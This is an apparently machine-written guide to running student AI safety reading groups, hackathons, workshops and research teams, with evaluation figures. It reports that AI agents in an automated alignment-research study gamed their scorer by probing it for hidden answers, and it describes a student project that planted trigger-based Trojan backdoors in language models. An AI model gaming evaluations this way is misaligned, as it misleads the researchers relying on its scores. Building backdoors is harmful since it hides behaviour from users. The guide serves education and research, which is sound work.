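An open reading group reaches more people and needs less administration, while a closed one can assume shared knowledge and pick harder papers. In January 2026, BLISS let anyone register but required the host to approve each person. Zurich's advice about background is probably enough for a small student group, which has little need to limit attendance and depends on each regular member. A closed group makes more sense once there are enough people to run a second group for beginners.

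A presenter can put the paper in context and give people who haven't read it a way in, but the meeting may turn into a lecture. Another commenter on the guide described academic groups in which the presenter attacks a paper that its authors aren't there to defend. The criticisms are sometimes wrong, and the commenter suspected that hearing them every week made doctoral students afraid to write. Inviting an author, as the Zurich group did, helps with this problem. Safe AI Lausanne's earlier *AI Reading Group* series addressed it by having participants clear up together what they hadn't understood before discussing the paper's strengths and weaknesses. They could add questions to a shared document beforehand.

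Groups that let everyone choose the next paper, like the one linked to AI Safety Danmark, get a topic that at least some people want to read about. BLISS also took proposals from its group in 2023, but its later series all have a theme. A theme lets one paper prepare people for the next. BLISS's spring 2026 season began with a paper on why training a model to give bad advice in one narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely, followed by one on whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. A short series also gives its leader a set end date. A new group could begin with three papers on one theme and then let people vote on the next theme, which would keep most of the benefits of both approaches.

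### A session on one paper

The paper the Bonn group discussed on 12 May 2026 was four weeks old at the time. It would also suit a mixed group, because it has a plain-language summary and its results are easy to argue about.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested whether AI agents can do alignment research largely by themselves. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the judgements of a less capable one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than they are. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

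PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. A student that reaches 65% after learning from the teacher has closed a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. (These percentages are invented.)

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They tried out ideas, shared results on a forum and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

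The methods worked less well elsewhere. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on code, which was about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic calls the method in that trial the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. A presenter who reads both versions can use this discrepancy to show why people should check the paper behind a company's announcement.

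The agents also cheated. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. In the coding task, some ran the code to see whether it worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

A newcomer needs five ideas to follow this:

- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on examples of a particular task.
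- A label is the answer attached to an example. The weak teacher's labels are often wrong.
- Held-out data are examples that researchers keep back, to check that a method works on cases it hasn't seen.
- Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, like the video-game agent that exploits a bug.
- Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check themselves.

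The questions should be specific. In the experience of one commenter on the biosecurity organiser's guide, very specific questions lead to much better discussions than big-picture ones. Four that would suit this paper are:

1. The agents could send in predictions as often as they liked. How much of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 might come from learning the test, and do the results on maths and code settle the matter?
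2. Two people tuned four known methods for a week, while nine agents worked for 800 hours and could invent new ones. What would a fair comparison between people and agents look like?
3. The weak model makes honest mistakes, and the strong one has no reason to mislead it. Would the same methods work if the strong model were trying to deceive its supervisor?
4. The authors think the hard part of alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing good tests. Which problem in AI safety would you hand over to agents today, and which would you not, because nobody knows how to score it?

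An hour, as in Bonn, is enough for people who have read the paper. A mixed group will need about 90 minutes:

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | People arrive and give their names. The host says that basic questions are welcome. |
| 10–30 | Everyone reads the plain-language summary in silence and writes down one question. Anyone who has already read it turns to the paper's section on reward hacking. |
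| 30–40 | The presenter works through the PGR example and clears up confusion. |
| 40–65 | Groups of three or four each discuss two of the four questions. |
| 65–80 | Each group shares its main disagreement, and everyone discusses it. |
| 80–90 | The group picks the next paper and a presenter. The host tells newcomers when the next introductory course starts. |

Twenty minutes should be enough to read the summary, even for slow readers. Organisers at Harvard and MIT, who had participants read during course meetings, found that slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones. Small groups keep the discussion manageable when twenty people come. The Data Ethics & Society Reading Group, for example, spends 25 to 30 minutes in groups of five or six before everyone comes back together.

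People who join by video need a small group of their own and a shared document for their questions. The Los Angeles organisers avoided echo by having everyone in the room join the call too, with only one microphone on and the other laptops' speakers muted.

For the next meeting, the group could read a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. In their study, AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced the problems significantly, but Anthropic cautioned that it had not tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. People who had argued about the fourth question would have new evidence to discuss.

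### Signs of failure

Falling attendance often has more to do with the calendar than with the meetings. More than 20 people showed interest in Ninell's Berkeley group, but it "pretty much died out" after a closing retreat. She thought this was partly because most participants were students who went back to their universities. Continental groups face the same break every summer. Organisers can plan for it by ending on a set date and announcing the first paper of the autumn before everyone leaves.

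If attendance falls mid-semester, the meetings may be the problem. Ninell found that people slacked off more when things were more casual, and recommended clear rules, a proper room and food. A session with no scheduled presenter is another early warning. The Danish group had one on 20 April, which is not unusual, but several in a row would mean that the same few people are doing most of the work.

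When two people do all the talking, the others may not have read the paper or may be deferring to someone who sounds like an expert. A few minutes of silent writing before the discussion helps in both cases, as do groups of three or four. Ninell also asked participants not to mention their backgrounds. She reported that they questioned more and deferred less, although some still showed off a little maths. The two talkers may not realise they are dominating, and it is often enough for the host to mention it to them privately.

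Newcomers who don't return are harder to notice, because a dozen regulars can make every meeting look healthy. The host can write down who comes for the first time and check a month later how many have been back. One or two missing people mean little, since some will have come out of curiosity or have a lecture at the same time. If nearly all of them disappear, the host should ask a few of them why. If the papers were too difficult, an introductory course would suit them better. Until the next one starts, the group can hold an occasional session that doesn't require a technical background, like Zurich's on the pause debate.

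## Running technical workshops, hackathons and student research

Students who have read about a method often want to try it. A group can offer them a hackathon, where teams spend a weekend on a small project and submit a report, or a coding workshop, where everyone works through the same exercise with an instructor nearby. It can also set up a research team that spends months on one question under a supervisor. The table is a rough guide to what each format requires.

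| | Hackathon | Coding workshop | Research team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A weekend | Two hours to several full days | A semester or more |
| Organisers' skills | Mostly logistics, if a larger organisation supplies the content | Enough programming to fix other people's code | Enough experience to recognise a feasible question |
| Mentors | On call all weekend, often online | An instructor in the room | A supervisor who meets the team regularly |
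| Computing | Laptops and free credits from sponsors | A free online notebook, for small models | Sometimes rented graphics processors |
| Money | Mostly food | Food, and perhaps a room | Little apart from computing |

### Hosting a site of a worldwide hackathon

Most of the continental hackathons with a published record were local sites of events run by Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation that uses hackathons to find potential researchers. By November 2025 it counted 45 hackathons, more than 5,000 participants and 485 submitted reports. People can take part online from anywhere, and local groups host those who prefer to work together in person.

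Apart chooses the theme, recruits speakers and judges, and prepares starter material. The local group advertises the event, provides food, and finds a room with reliable wifi. It usually also needs its own sign-up form to know how much food to order.

The weekend begins with a talk on Friday evening, and then teams of up to six start work. After trying several ways of grouping people who come alone, Apart's staff found that it works best to have them share project ideas online beforehand and form teams around those ideas, rather than match them by background. They also recommend starter code that participants can turn into a project worth submitting by copying it and running two commands. Few people abuse this by handing in the template.

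Teams submit a short report on Sunday evening and prepare a five-minute presentation. At the December 2022 event, participants then had three days to vote on one another's projects before the judges chose the winners. Apart usually asks judges how far a project advances the topic, how much it would help AI safety, and whether the work is sound enough for others to repeat. The two judges in December 2022, including Esben Kran, who ran Apart, ranked the entries separately and agreed on the top four and the honourable mention.

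Two days seems to be about the right length for a hackathon. Apart's one-day events rarely produced original work, because many teams have no working code until Sunday morning. Apart's staff say that participants who have three weeks spend less time on the project than they would in a weekend.

Apart estimates that a hackathon for more than 300 people costs about $12,500, and its partners give each team $400 of free computing. A local site costs much less. A first-time organiser in Bogotá reported that a 2026 site for 33 people cost about $3,430, or $104 each, with nearly half spent on food. Apart paid most of this, and the organiser worked unpaid. A European group with a free university room would save the rent but probably pay more for meals. Funding for sites has changed over the years, so a group should settle who pays for the food before advertising it.

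### Delft's hackathons

The Delft Initiative was only weeks old when it held its first hackathon, on testing AI systems. Delta doesn't name the organisation behind the event, but it was almost certainly the Dutch site of Apart's AI Testing Hackathon of 16 to 18 December 2022. Apart had advertised Delft as a location, and Jan Wehner, one of the Delft organisers, led one of the teams. Such a new group could hardly have found speakers, judges and $2,200 in prize money on its own. No details are available of the second Delft hackathon's theme or projects.

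Apart Research reported that 63 people signed up for the December event worldwide and 34 of them submitted a total of 11 entries. Besides the Dutch site, there were sites in Paris, Oxford, Aarhus and Mexico City.

Wehner's team, with Joep Storm, Tijmen van Graft and Jaouad Hidayat, received the honourable mention for *This Is Fine(-tuning)*, a benchmark, or standard test, of how well a language model resists bad training data. The team imagined a model that keeps learning while in use, and an attacker who feeds it wrong examples. The benchmark takes tasks such as arithmetic and spotting translation errors, trains the model further on data with varying shares of wrong answers, and records how far its performance falls. A smaller fall means a more robust model. The team's summary doesn't report any measurements.

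A reader found a serious flaw in the test. It rewards models for learning slowly, which is a disadvantage almost everywhere else. A model that answered 42 to every question would get a perfect score, because no amount of bad data could change its answers. The reader suggested training a model on good data and on poisoned data and comparing how much it learned from each. A discussion like this is a good outcome for a first project, since the team had a definite idea that somebody could criticise. The judges were concerned instead that extending the method might require a new benchmark for every task.

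In a project that probably came out of the Paris site, Clément Dumas, Liam Imadache and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an organiser there, planted Trojans in language models. These are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The team combined several triggers in one model by adding together the changes that each piece of training had made to the model's internal numbers. They also tried methods of detecting Trojans, and concluded that attacks were well ahead of defences. To let others check, they published models with undisclosed triggers and offered €50 to the first person to find one.

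Apart surveyed participants afterwards. Their stated likelihood of working on AI safety had risen by 10 percentage points, and they rated their willingness to recommend the event 8 out of 10. Apart didn't say how many people responded, and participants who had given up by Saturday were probably less likely to respond.

TU Delft later hosted a different kind of hackathon, in which teams had two days to write a business proposal and build a prototype. Entrepreneur First, an investor in start-up founders, held the *AI Safety Hackathon* jointly with Apart and the university on 11 and 12 November, probably in 2023, when those dates fell on a weekend. People applied for one of 40 places, and teams formed in the week before. The jury included a safety researcher from Google DeepMind and an AI policy expert from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs. OpenAI and Replicate supplied credits for using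 their models, and the French company OVH supplied computing. Winners could get three to six months of mentoring from Apart, including help with writing a paper and paying conference fees.

The event page advertised a glimpse of "billion-dollar markets". That can attract engineers who would never come to a reading group, and a student group could hardly assemble such a jury alone. But a team with a business to pitch has a reason to choose problems that customers already pay to solve. These include some safety problems, such as defending a company's chatbot against attacks, but it is harder to sell work on others, such as what to do about a model that deceives its developers.

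### Groningen and other sites

AISIG, the Groningen group, lists six hackathons between May 2023 and March 2025 on its events page, *Get Involved*. Their themes ranged from machine learning reliability to AI policy, which suits the group's many law students. The most recent, the *Women In AI Safety Hackathon*, ran from 7 to 9 March 2025 in the group's building. It required no experience of AI safety and had tracks in interpretability, public education, and social science. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, sponsored the interpretability track. BlueDot Impact sponsored the public education track, where teams could design a safety game for people without technical knowledge. AISIG has not published attendance figures or results.

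42AI, the AI association at the coding school 42, hosted the Paris site of the same event and had never run a research hackathon before. More than 350 people took part worldwide. 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety* lists five entries from Paris, including work on bias in software that screens CVs, safeguards for medical chatbots, and measuring which paths through a neural network a test exercises. Most of the participants were writing a research paper for the first time. The page doesn't give the projects' findings, so readers can't judge their quality from it.

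An AI club or effective altruism chapter can host a research sprint site in a city with no AI safety group. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024) lists Groningen, Gothenburg and Copenhagen among nine sites and thanks EA Denmark, which presumably hosted the Danish one. For students in Copenhagen, this may be the easiest way to start something, because they could see who turns up over one weekend before committing to a semester's course.

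### When a hackathon goes wrong

Sign-ups are a poor guide to how many people will do the work. A little over half of those who signed up for the December 2022 event submitted something, as did about 60 of 153 at the democracy sprint. An organiser in Budapest had about 13 sign-ups for a first hackathon; ten people came and seven stayed for most of it. The second drew about 45 applications, but only about half of the applicants came, and fewer stayed. The organiser's remedy was to ask applicants on Wednesday to confirm by Thursday, because people who had confirmed earlier often didn't come. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, a local site of another Apart event, lists 23 people, which may also overstate how many worked through the weekend.

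Beginners may also get stuck without telling anyone. Apart answers questions on Discord, but the Budapest organiser found that newcomers were too shy to post there, and recommended visiting every team about twice a day. Early milestones make it easier to see who needs help. A team might list three to five ideas, choose one and present a short proposal to the organisers, then report its progress halfway through. A team with no proposal by Saturday lunchtime needs help, but one with a clear question and no working code may be fine, because many good projects come together on Sunday.

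Teams with uneven experience are another risk, because the most experienced member can take over without noticing that someone else has stopped following. The Budapest organiser asked on the sign-up form whether people preferred to work with other newcomers or with someone more experienced.

A successful hackathon can also fail to lead to further work. Apart invites the most promising teams to the Studio, a programme of four to six weeks, and some go on to a fellowship of four to six months. Only 45 hackathon participants went through the Studio between December 2024 and November 2025. In a post asking for donations, Apart counted 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 people placed at other organisations since it began. It admits that it has kept little data on what people at local sites did afterwards, though organisers in Paris and elsewhere reported several career changes.

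Most participants will therefore hear nothing further unless the local group contacts them. The Budapest organiser cautioned that even people who loved the weekend don't sign up for the next course by default. The group can judge the weekend better by how many participants accept an invitation to a dated event, sent within a day or two, than by how enthusiastic they were on Sunday. If nobody from the hackathon comes to another activity in the following two months, it has done little more than give some students a pleasant weekend.

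### Coding workshops

No continental student group appears to have published a lesson plan for a coding workshop. The Groningen event most like one was the "Reprogramming AI Models" hackathon of 22 to 24 November 2024, where participants examined models' internal workings and built tools to display and change them. The ten-day bootcamp at EPFL was more ambitious, but its grant record doesn't list each day's activities.

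A common first exercise in interpretability takes about two hours and needs only a small, older language model such as GPT-2, which runs in a free online notebook. Participants study attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. GPT-2's smallest version has 144 of them. The exercise goes like this:

1. Participants give the model a string of random words, followed by the same string again. The model can't guess the words the first time, but predicts them well the second time.
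2. They display where each head is "looking". Some heads look back from a word to whatever followed that word last time. Researchers call these induction heads.
3. They switch those heads off and measure how much worse the model predicts the repeated words.
4. They switch off the same number of randomly chosen heads and compare.

Beginners tend to skip the last step, which teaches the most. Removing any part of a model may make it worse, so the result means something only if removing the induction heads does far more harm than removing other heads. Participants who switch off a single head may see almost no change, because several heads do the same job. Instructors should know this in advance so that they don't mistake a correct result for an error.

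The exercise leads to real research. In one of the winning projects from December 2022, Alex Foote tracked a model's errors on different groups of words during the stage of training when induction heads develop. He found a moment when the errors jumped for most words but fell for a small set. A student who has finished the workshop can understand why this is odd and think of ways to investigate it.

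In the 2024 poll, organisers split on whether student groups should run intensive machine learning training. By 5 votes to 3.5, they rejected the claim that such bootcamps demand too much commitment to be worth running. The written summary was less favourable to bootcamps and mentioned that many groups struggle to keep participants. Voters more clearly preferred a few long, intense sessions to short weekly ones, by 6 to 2. A programmer interrupted after an hour can spend much of the next session working out where they were, and a sprint also leaves less time for people to drop out.

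They opposed coding in introductory courses partly for practical reasons. Some organisers had found that few people completed coding exercises at home, and a law student may reasonably leave a discussion course that turns into programming. A separate workshop avoids both problems, and the group can advertise it to interested course participants.

Organisers agreed that only people who can help others debug their code should run intensive training. Since 2024 this requirement has been less of an obstacle, because chatbots can fix most beginner errors in seconds. But participants who paste in a chatbot's answer may finish the notebook without understanding it. To test their understanding, the instructor can ask everyone to predict a result before running the code, which is quick to check and hard to fake.

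A workshop is failing if participants are still installing software after half an hour, or if the same few people answer every question while the rest wait for the solution. Organisers can catch most of these problems beforehand by testing the exercise on one member who has never done it. If half the participants are missing from the second session, the first was probably too hard or too slow, and the organisers should ask those who left which it was. Students who want much more training can apply to ARENA, an in-person bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks. Its ninth round began on 5 October 2026.

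### Student research teams

The clearest example of a research team is the interpretability group that Leonard Bereska supervises at AI Safety Amsterdam. Bereska already works on the topic and the members have studied machine learning, which are the two hardest things to arrange. In June 2026, AI Safety Amsterdam still listed no finished project from the team.

A team with one unfinished project may still be doing well. Interpretability is hard, master's students have exams, and a few months of supervised work may teach them a lot even if they never publish. But outsiders can't tell a slow project from a stalled one unless the team posts occasional short updates that include what didn't work.

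AISIG, in Groningen, has tried to open research to more people. *Research & Discussion Groups* announced groups for autumn 2024, open to all students, on subjects from interpretability to AI's effects on democracy, because the organisers saw too few local opportunities to study a single safety topic in depth. AISIG also helps with computing costs and matches students with supervisors from any discipline who have at least a doctorate or comparable research experience. Students without a supervisor can still look for collaborators, which is easier to arrange, but they then have nobody to tell them if their question is too large.

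The 2024 organisers voted 7 to 5 that research projects are generally a good activity after the introductory course. One argument for them is that some members want something to do once they have finished the course. The sceptics argued that teaching basic research skills isn't what student groups do best unless they have very capable graduate students, and that a university's own labs often offer undergraduates a better start. Groups that had tried research projects reported mixed success at most.

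Groups can instead send members to outside mentoring programmes such as SPAR. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, and undergraduates can apply. At around 5 hours a week, a student could take part alongside a full timetable and stay active in the local group.

Both sides may be right about different groups. A group with a doctoral student like Bereska can give three or four master's students closer supervision than they would get online. Without one, a research team is usually several beginners choosing a topic none of them can judge, and the organisers would help more by reading members' applications to SPAR. A group can also start with a hackathon, then look for a supervisor for any team that wants to continue. The supervisor then sees a finished draft before agreeing, and the students already know whether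 they can work together.

Research teams tend to fail slowly. Meetings move from weekly to monthly, the question keeps changing, and the member who was going to run the main experiment stops replying. Often the team never agreed on what result would count as an answer. It can prevent some of this by writing down at the start its question in one sentence, its first experiment, and a date for summarizing the results in writing, whatever they are. A team that can't write that sentence after three or four meetings should choose a smaller question or repeat a published result first.

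Dependence on one supervisor is harder to fix. Supervisors who are doctoral students graduate, and a team may lose its only experienced member in the middle of a project. A second supervisor who attends occasionally offers some protection. So does a shared folder with the code and notes from failed experiments, because new members can then avoid repeating them.

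## Judging whether a group works

Funders and new committees will eventually ask what a group has achieved. Attendance is the easiest figure to give them, but it is a poor measure of the group's effect, because someone can attend every session and learn nothing, or change career after a single conversation. Attendance does help organisers judge whether the publicity worked and the evening was convenient, and a fall in attendance is a useful warning.

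When Gabriel Wu started at Harvard, the university had no formal AI safety group, only seven to ten people who met every week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. Wu joined them, later directed the Harvard group and now works on alignment at OpenAI. He gives much of the credit to students who kept nudging him to apply for things. Judged by attendance, those dinners would have ranked below almost any panel discussion. Wu told his story to Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), in which Bergal argues for recruiting and training more people. Bergal admits cherry-picking the examples to some extent, so Wu's case shows what can happen in a small group but not how often it does.

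### What a group can measure

A group can try to find out what people learned, whether they would have met the subject anyway, and what they did next.

Learning is the easiest of these to test, though groups more often ask whether people enjoyed themselves. The German organisers of AI Safety Collab asked participants to rate the facilitators and the value of the sessions, and both ratings averaged between 4 and 4.3 out of 5. A student can give a session the top rating and still believe that a dangerous system could just be switched off. Delft's application form already tests this well by asking for a five-minute answer to "if it causes harm, just turn it off". A group could set the same question in the first and last sessions, on paper so that nobody consults a chatbot. A facilitator from another cohort could then mark the answers without knowing which came first.

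Another measure is what organisers often call "counterfactual impact", the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. A computer science student who already reads alignment papers will probably find a course somewhere, so a local group adds little beyond company. But a law student who had never heard of the subject may have learned everything they know about it from the group. No one can observe what a person would otherwise have done, so groups ask participants to guess.

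What people did next is easier to check because it is a matter of fact. They may have written a thesis on the subject, led a cohort, applied to a mentoring programme or decided that the field wasn't for them. All of this takes time, so a survey on the last evening can record only intentions.

### What the German figures show

AIS Collab Germany asked participants about all of this except learning, and published the results and the number of replies. About half of respondents in winter 2023 and a quarter in summer 2024 said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety. In both rounds, about a quarter planned a related career.

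Only about 18 of the 63 people who attended at least once replied in winter, and about 8 of 60 in summer. "Half" in winter means about nine people, and "a quarter" in summer means two. If two more of the summer respondents had given the same answer, the two rounds would have been level, so the apparent fall from a half to a quarter is no reason to think the course had become less useful.

Most participants didn't reply, and the result could be almost anything depending on how they would have answered. The table shows how many participants would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety, under different assumptions about the missing answers.

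| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Answered the survey | about 18 | about 8 |
| Would not otherwise have engaged, among those who answered | about 9 | about 2 |
| Total if this was true of none of the others | 9 (14%) | 2 (3%) |
| Total if the others were half as likely to say so | 20 (32%) | 8 or 9 (14%) |
| Total if the others were equally likely to say so | 31 or 32 (50%) | 15 (25%) |
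| Total if this was true of all the others | 54 (86%) | 54 (90%) |

The same calculation for career plans gives 4 or 5 people in winter if none of those who didn't reply had such plans, and about 16 if they resembled those who did. In summer the range is 2 to 15.

The two extremes are unlikely, and for careers the lower half of the range is more plausible. The organisers sent the main survey at the end of the course, after most of the less committed participants had left. People with career plans had the most reason to stay and probably to fill in the survey. The bias in the other question could go either way. Some who dropped out may never have heard of AI safety before, which would make the true share higher than the survey result. But someone who came to one session and forgot about it hardly counts as a success, even if they would never otherwise have come across the subject.

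In winter, the career group included people planning an internship or a thesis, but the top of the report describes their plans as "a long-term career in AI Safety". A master's student who intends to write one thesis on interpretability has made a much smaller commitment than that. The top of the report also presents shares of those who answered as shares of all participants. AIS Collab Germany does warn that the results are "indicative rather than definitive" and gives the response rates. Few groups publish enough for an outsider to make these corrections, and a group that copies the German survey should publish the same details.

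### What a finisher costs

AIS Collab Germany estimates the organisational effort at 9 to 10 hours for each person who finished, and considers this similar to other introductory programmes. Since 68 people finished over the two rounds, the total was between 612 and 680 hours. The cost per person looks very different depending on whom the organisers count:

| Hours divided among | People | Hours each |
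|---|---|---|
| Everyone who attended at least once | 123 | 5 to 5.5 |
| Everyone who finished | 68 | 9 to 10 |
| Those with career plans, if a quarter of all participants had them | about 31 | 20 to 22 |
| Those with career plans, counting only survey answers | 6 or 7 | about 90 to 110 |

Open Philanthropy used to pay American undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour for organising. At those rates, the organising time for each German finisher would have cost roughly $190 to $270, although nobody paid this.

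The real figure may be higher than 9 to 10 hours per finisher, which works out to 270 to 300 hours for the winter round. If each of the 16 moderators spent two hours a week preparing and leading a session for eight weeks, they alone put in 256 hours. That leaves very little time for handling 118 applications, forming groups and chasing absentees. If the estimate covers only the organisers' time, the total was nearer 18 hours per finisher.

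The Hungarian organiser claimed that AI Safety Collab had served about 400 people for the price of a premium Zoom account, and concluded that it was more cost-effective than BlueDot, though with a much smaller impact. That is almost certainly right if only money is counted, but the claim also leaves out volunteers' hours. At the German rate of 5 to 5.5 hours per participant, serving 400 people would have taken volunteers 2,000 to 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. At the American student wage, that time would be worth $42,000 to $59,000.

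Volunteers' time has value even though nobody pays for it, because the same students could have studied, done research or led a cohort for BlueDot, which pays its facilitators. The cost per participant also leaves out what the volunteers learn. A student who leads a cohort for eight weeks learns the material better than most of the people in it. A fair comparison would include the value of the volunteers' time in the cost and count their learning as a benefit.

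Comparing a local course with BlueDot's also requires some idea of what the courses lead to. A commenter on the Hungarian organiser's essay proposed this measure:

cost-effectiveness = quality of participants' future research × years by which the course speeds up their careers ÷ cost per participant

A student group can estimate how many hours its course takes, but not how much sooner the course gets people into safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a course takes 10 volunteer hours per finisher and that one finisher in fifty starts safety work a year earlier because of it. The volunteers then spend 500 hours, perhaps three or four months of full-time work, to gain a year. If the course does this for only one finisher in five hundred, they spend 5,000 hours, which is more working time than they gain. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for any group on the continent.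 The Hungarian organiser thought the best groups might be more cost-effective than BlueDot, but doubted that anyone had looked at the question rigorously.

### The 2023 career survey

Advocates of founding more groups often rely on a single statistic. Chin and Rodskog, for example, write that a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks found that university groups were "the single most common career influence".

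Bergal published the figure in March 2026. It comes from a survey that Coefficient Giving ran, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, about what had influenced people's careers. Respondents included employees of AI labs, staff at technical, policy and training organisations, and promising people early in their careers, so some were likely to work on catastrophic risks but weren't yet doing so. In one section, respondents named, without prompting, the four influences most important to their current path. Answers could be anything, including "my partner".

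Of 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came next with 66 (20%), followed by effective altruism conferences with 38 (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, with 37 (11%). University groups were the most common answer, but three quarters of respondents left them out of their top four.

The groups' first place also depended on how the staff sorted the answers, and Bergal calls that sorting somewhat subjective. The staff put all university groups into one category but gave each writer a separate one. Yudkowsky, Will MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander together received 101 mentions. Some people will have named more than one of them, so fewer than 101 people named any of the six. Even so, a single category for books and blogs might well have rivalled the groups.

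Bergal also notes that the staff found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting themselves, and that people may have thought first of things the funder supported because it was the one asking. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, so Bergal advises against treating them as up to date.

The survey also can't show how often groups succeed, because it reached only people who had ended up in or near the field. Besides the 82, there may have been a thousand or twenty thousand group members who went on to something else. To estimate the odds for next year's participants, an organiser needs to find out what everyone who joined went on to do.

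The survey has little bearing on continental Europe. The Delft group began around the end of 2022 and the Amsterdam one in September 2023, too late to have influenced many of the respondents. "University group" also covers effective altruism groups, which Bergal thinks brought many more people into AI safety before 2023 than they do now. The published table doesn't break the results down by country. When the same funder ran a similar survey in 2020, 61% of respondents had studied at one of fifteen leading universities, and nearly a quarter had taken their first degree at Oxford, Cambridge or MIT. The people in Bergal's individual accounts mostly studied at similar universities, but Ryan Kidd and Marius Hobbhahn didn't. Kidd helped organise the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland in Australia, and ranks it first among the influences on his career. Hobbhahn, who studied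 in Tübingen and founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, credits personal grants, the MATS programme and people who already cared about the subject, and doesn't mention a student group.

The survey is reasonable evidence that some university groups, mostly at famous English-speaking universities, mattered a lot to some people who now work in the field. An organiser in Groningen or Aachen can cite it for that in a grant application, but it isn't proof that their own group works.

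### Criticism of the groups' aims

Critics of the groups mostly accept that they influence people, but object to the direction of that influence. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) described AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe as part of a growth strategy by the funder Open Philanthropy. According to the article, Open Philanthropy had set out to build a pipeline of young people who would join leading companies and push for change from inside. It paid many of the groups' student leaders, and the groups trained members in machine learning and helped them find jobs at AI start-ups and nonprofits.

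The funder hardly disputes this outline. Bergal describes the team's task as increasing the number of talented people who try to prevent global catastrophes, and says university groups are among the things it funds. The Groningen organisers can still be independent, as they claim, since a funder can hope for new researchers without telling anyone what to teach. But a newcomer may reasonably resent learning of that hope only in the fifth week. A sentence on the sign-up page saying who pays for the dinners and why would solve most of this.

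The academic paper *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes a deeper criticism. It examines how the community forms its beliefs through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It argues that moral conviction and claims to knowledge have fused in the community, and that outsiders need to understand this to evaluate claims that increasingly shape public debate. The worry for a student group is that a newcomer gets arguments, friends and career advice from the same dozen people, and may find it hard to reject one without losing the others.

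Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, told Bergal that he probably would not have seriously considered a career in AI safety without being around smart people who were planning one. He made most of his close friends in the Harvard group. A funder could see this as evidence that groups work, and a sceptic could see it as evidence that they work by social pressure. His account is consistent with both views, since people often take up both good and bad ideas through their friends.

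No continental group appears to have answered the paper directly, but some of their activities partly address it. The Zurich group has debated whether to pause AI development, and the Groningen group chose a syllabus that covers more kinds of harm. The 2024 organisers voted heavily for working with campus AI ethics clubs, whose members often think that a focus on catastrophe distracts from present injustices. A group could go further and give a critic of AI safety a full session of its course, with one of the critic's texts as the reading. Participants who decide to continue after hearing the best objections make a better decision than those who never heard them.

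People in the field also worry that the groups supply recruits to the companies they warn about. Commenters on Bergal's essay asked how many recruits end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. One argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of earlier efforts to get people interested in catastrophic risk, those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames such work for the labs must also credit it with the movement that takes the risks seriously. Bergal thinks that without either, the world would have faced the same dangers a little later and less prepared. The disagreement depends on how much the labs' founders sped up progress and whether people would have used the extra time well.

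Defenders of recruiting also cited figures from MATS. In one analysis, 49% of its alumni were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they have harmful aims), 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. That is about 3 people in capabilities for every 100 employed in safety. Someone from MATS replied that career data collected over time showed one person in capabilities for every eight in safety, or about 12 for every 100. They still thought the programme clearly worthwhile, because the capabilities field is so much larger that one more researcher there makes little difference.

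The MATS figures don't apply to student groups, because MATS chooses people who already want to do safety research, while an introductory course is also open to students who just want a job in AI. This difference matters most in Zurich, where Anthropic is hiring and a good course could also prepare students for interviews. Critics and defenders of frontier labs would also disagree about how to classify a safety job at one. A group can at least record where its former members work and what they do there, and let readers judge.

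One commenter had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills and interests, including people with years of experience in other worthwhile work. Someone replied that Kairos had tried to word its decision emails so that people better suited to something else would consider it, without discouraging those who only lacked confidence. But they also called the situation an emergency for which many people should drop what they were doing. A twenty-year-old may pay more attention to the talk of an emergency than to the suggestion of considering other work. Organisers who count career changes as successes have a reason to pressure people into AI work, perhaps without noticing.

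### Measures a volunteer group could keep

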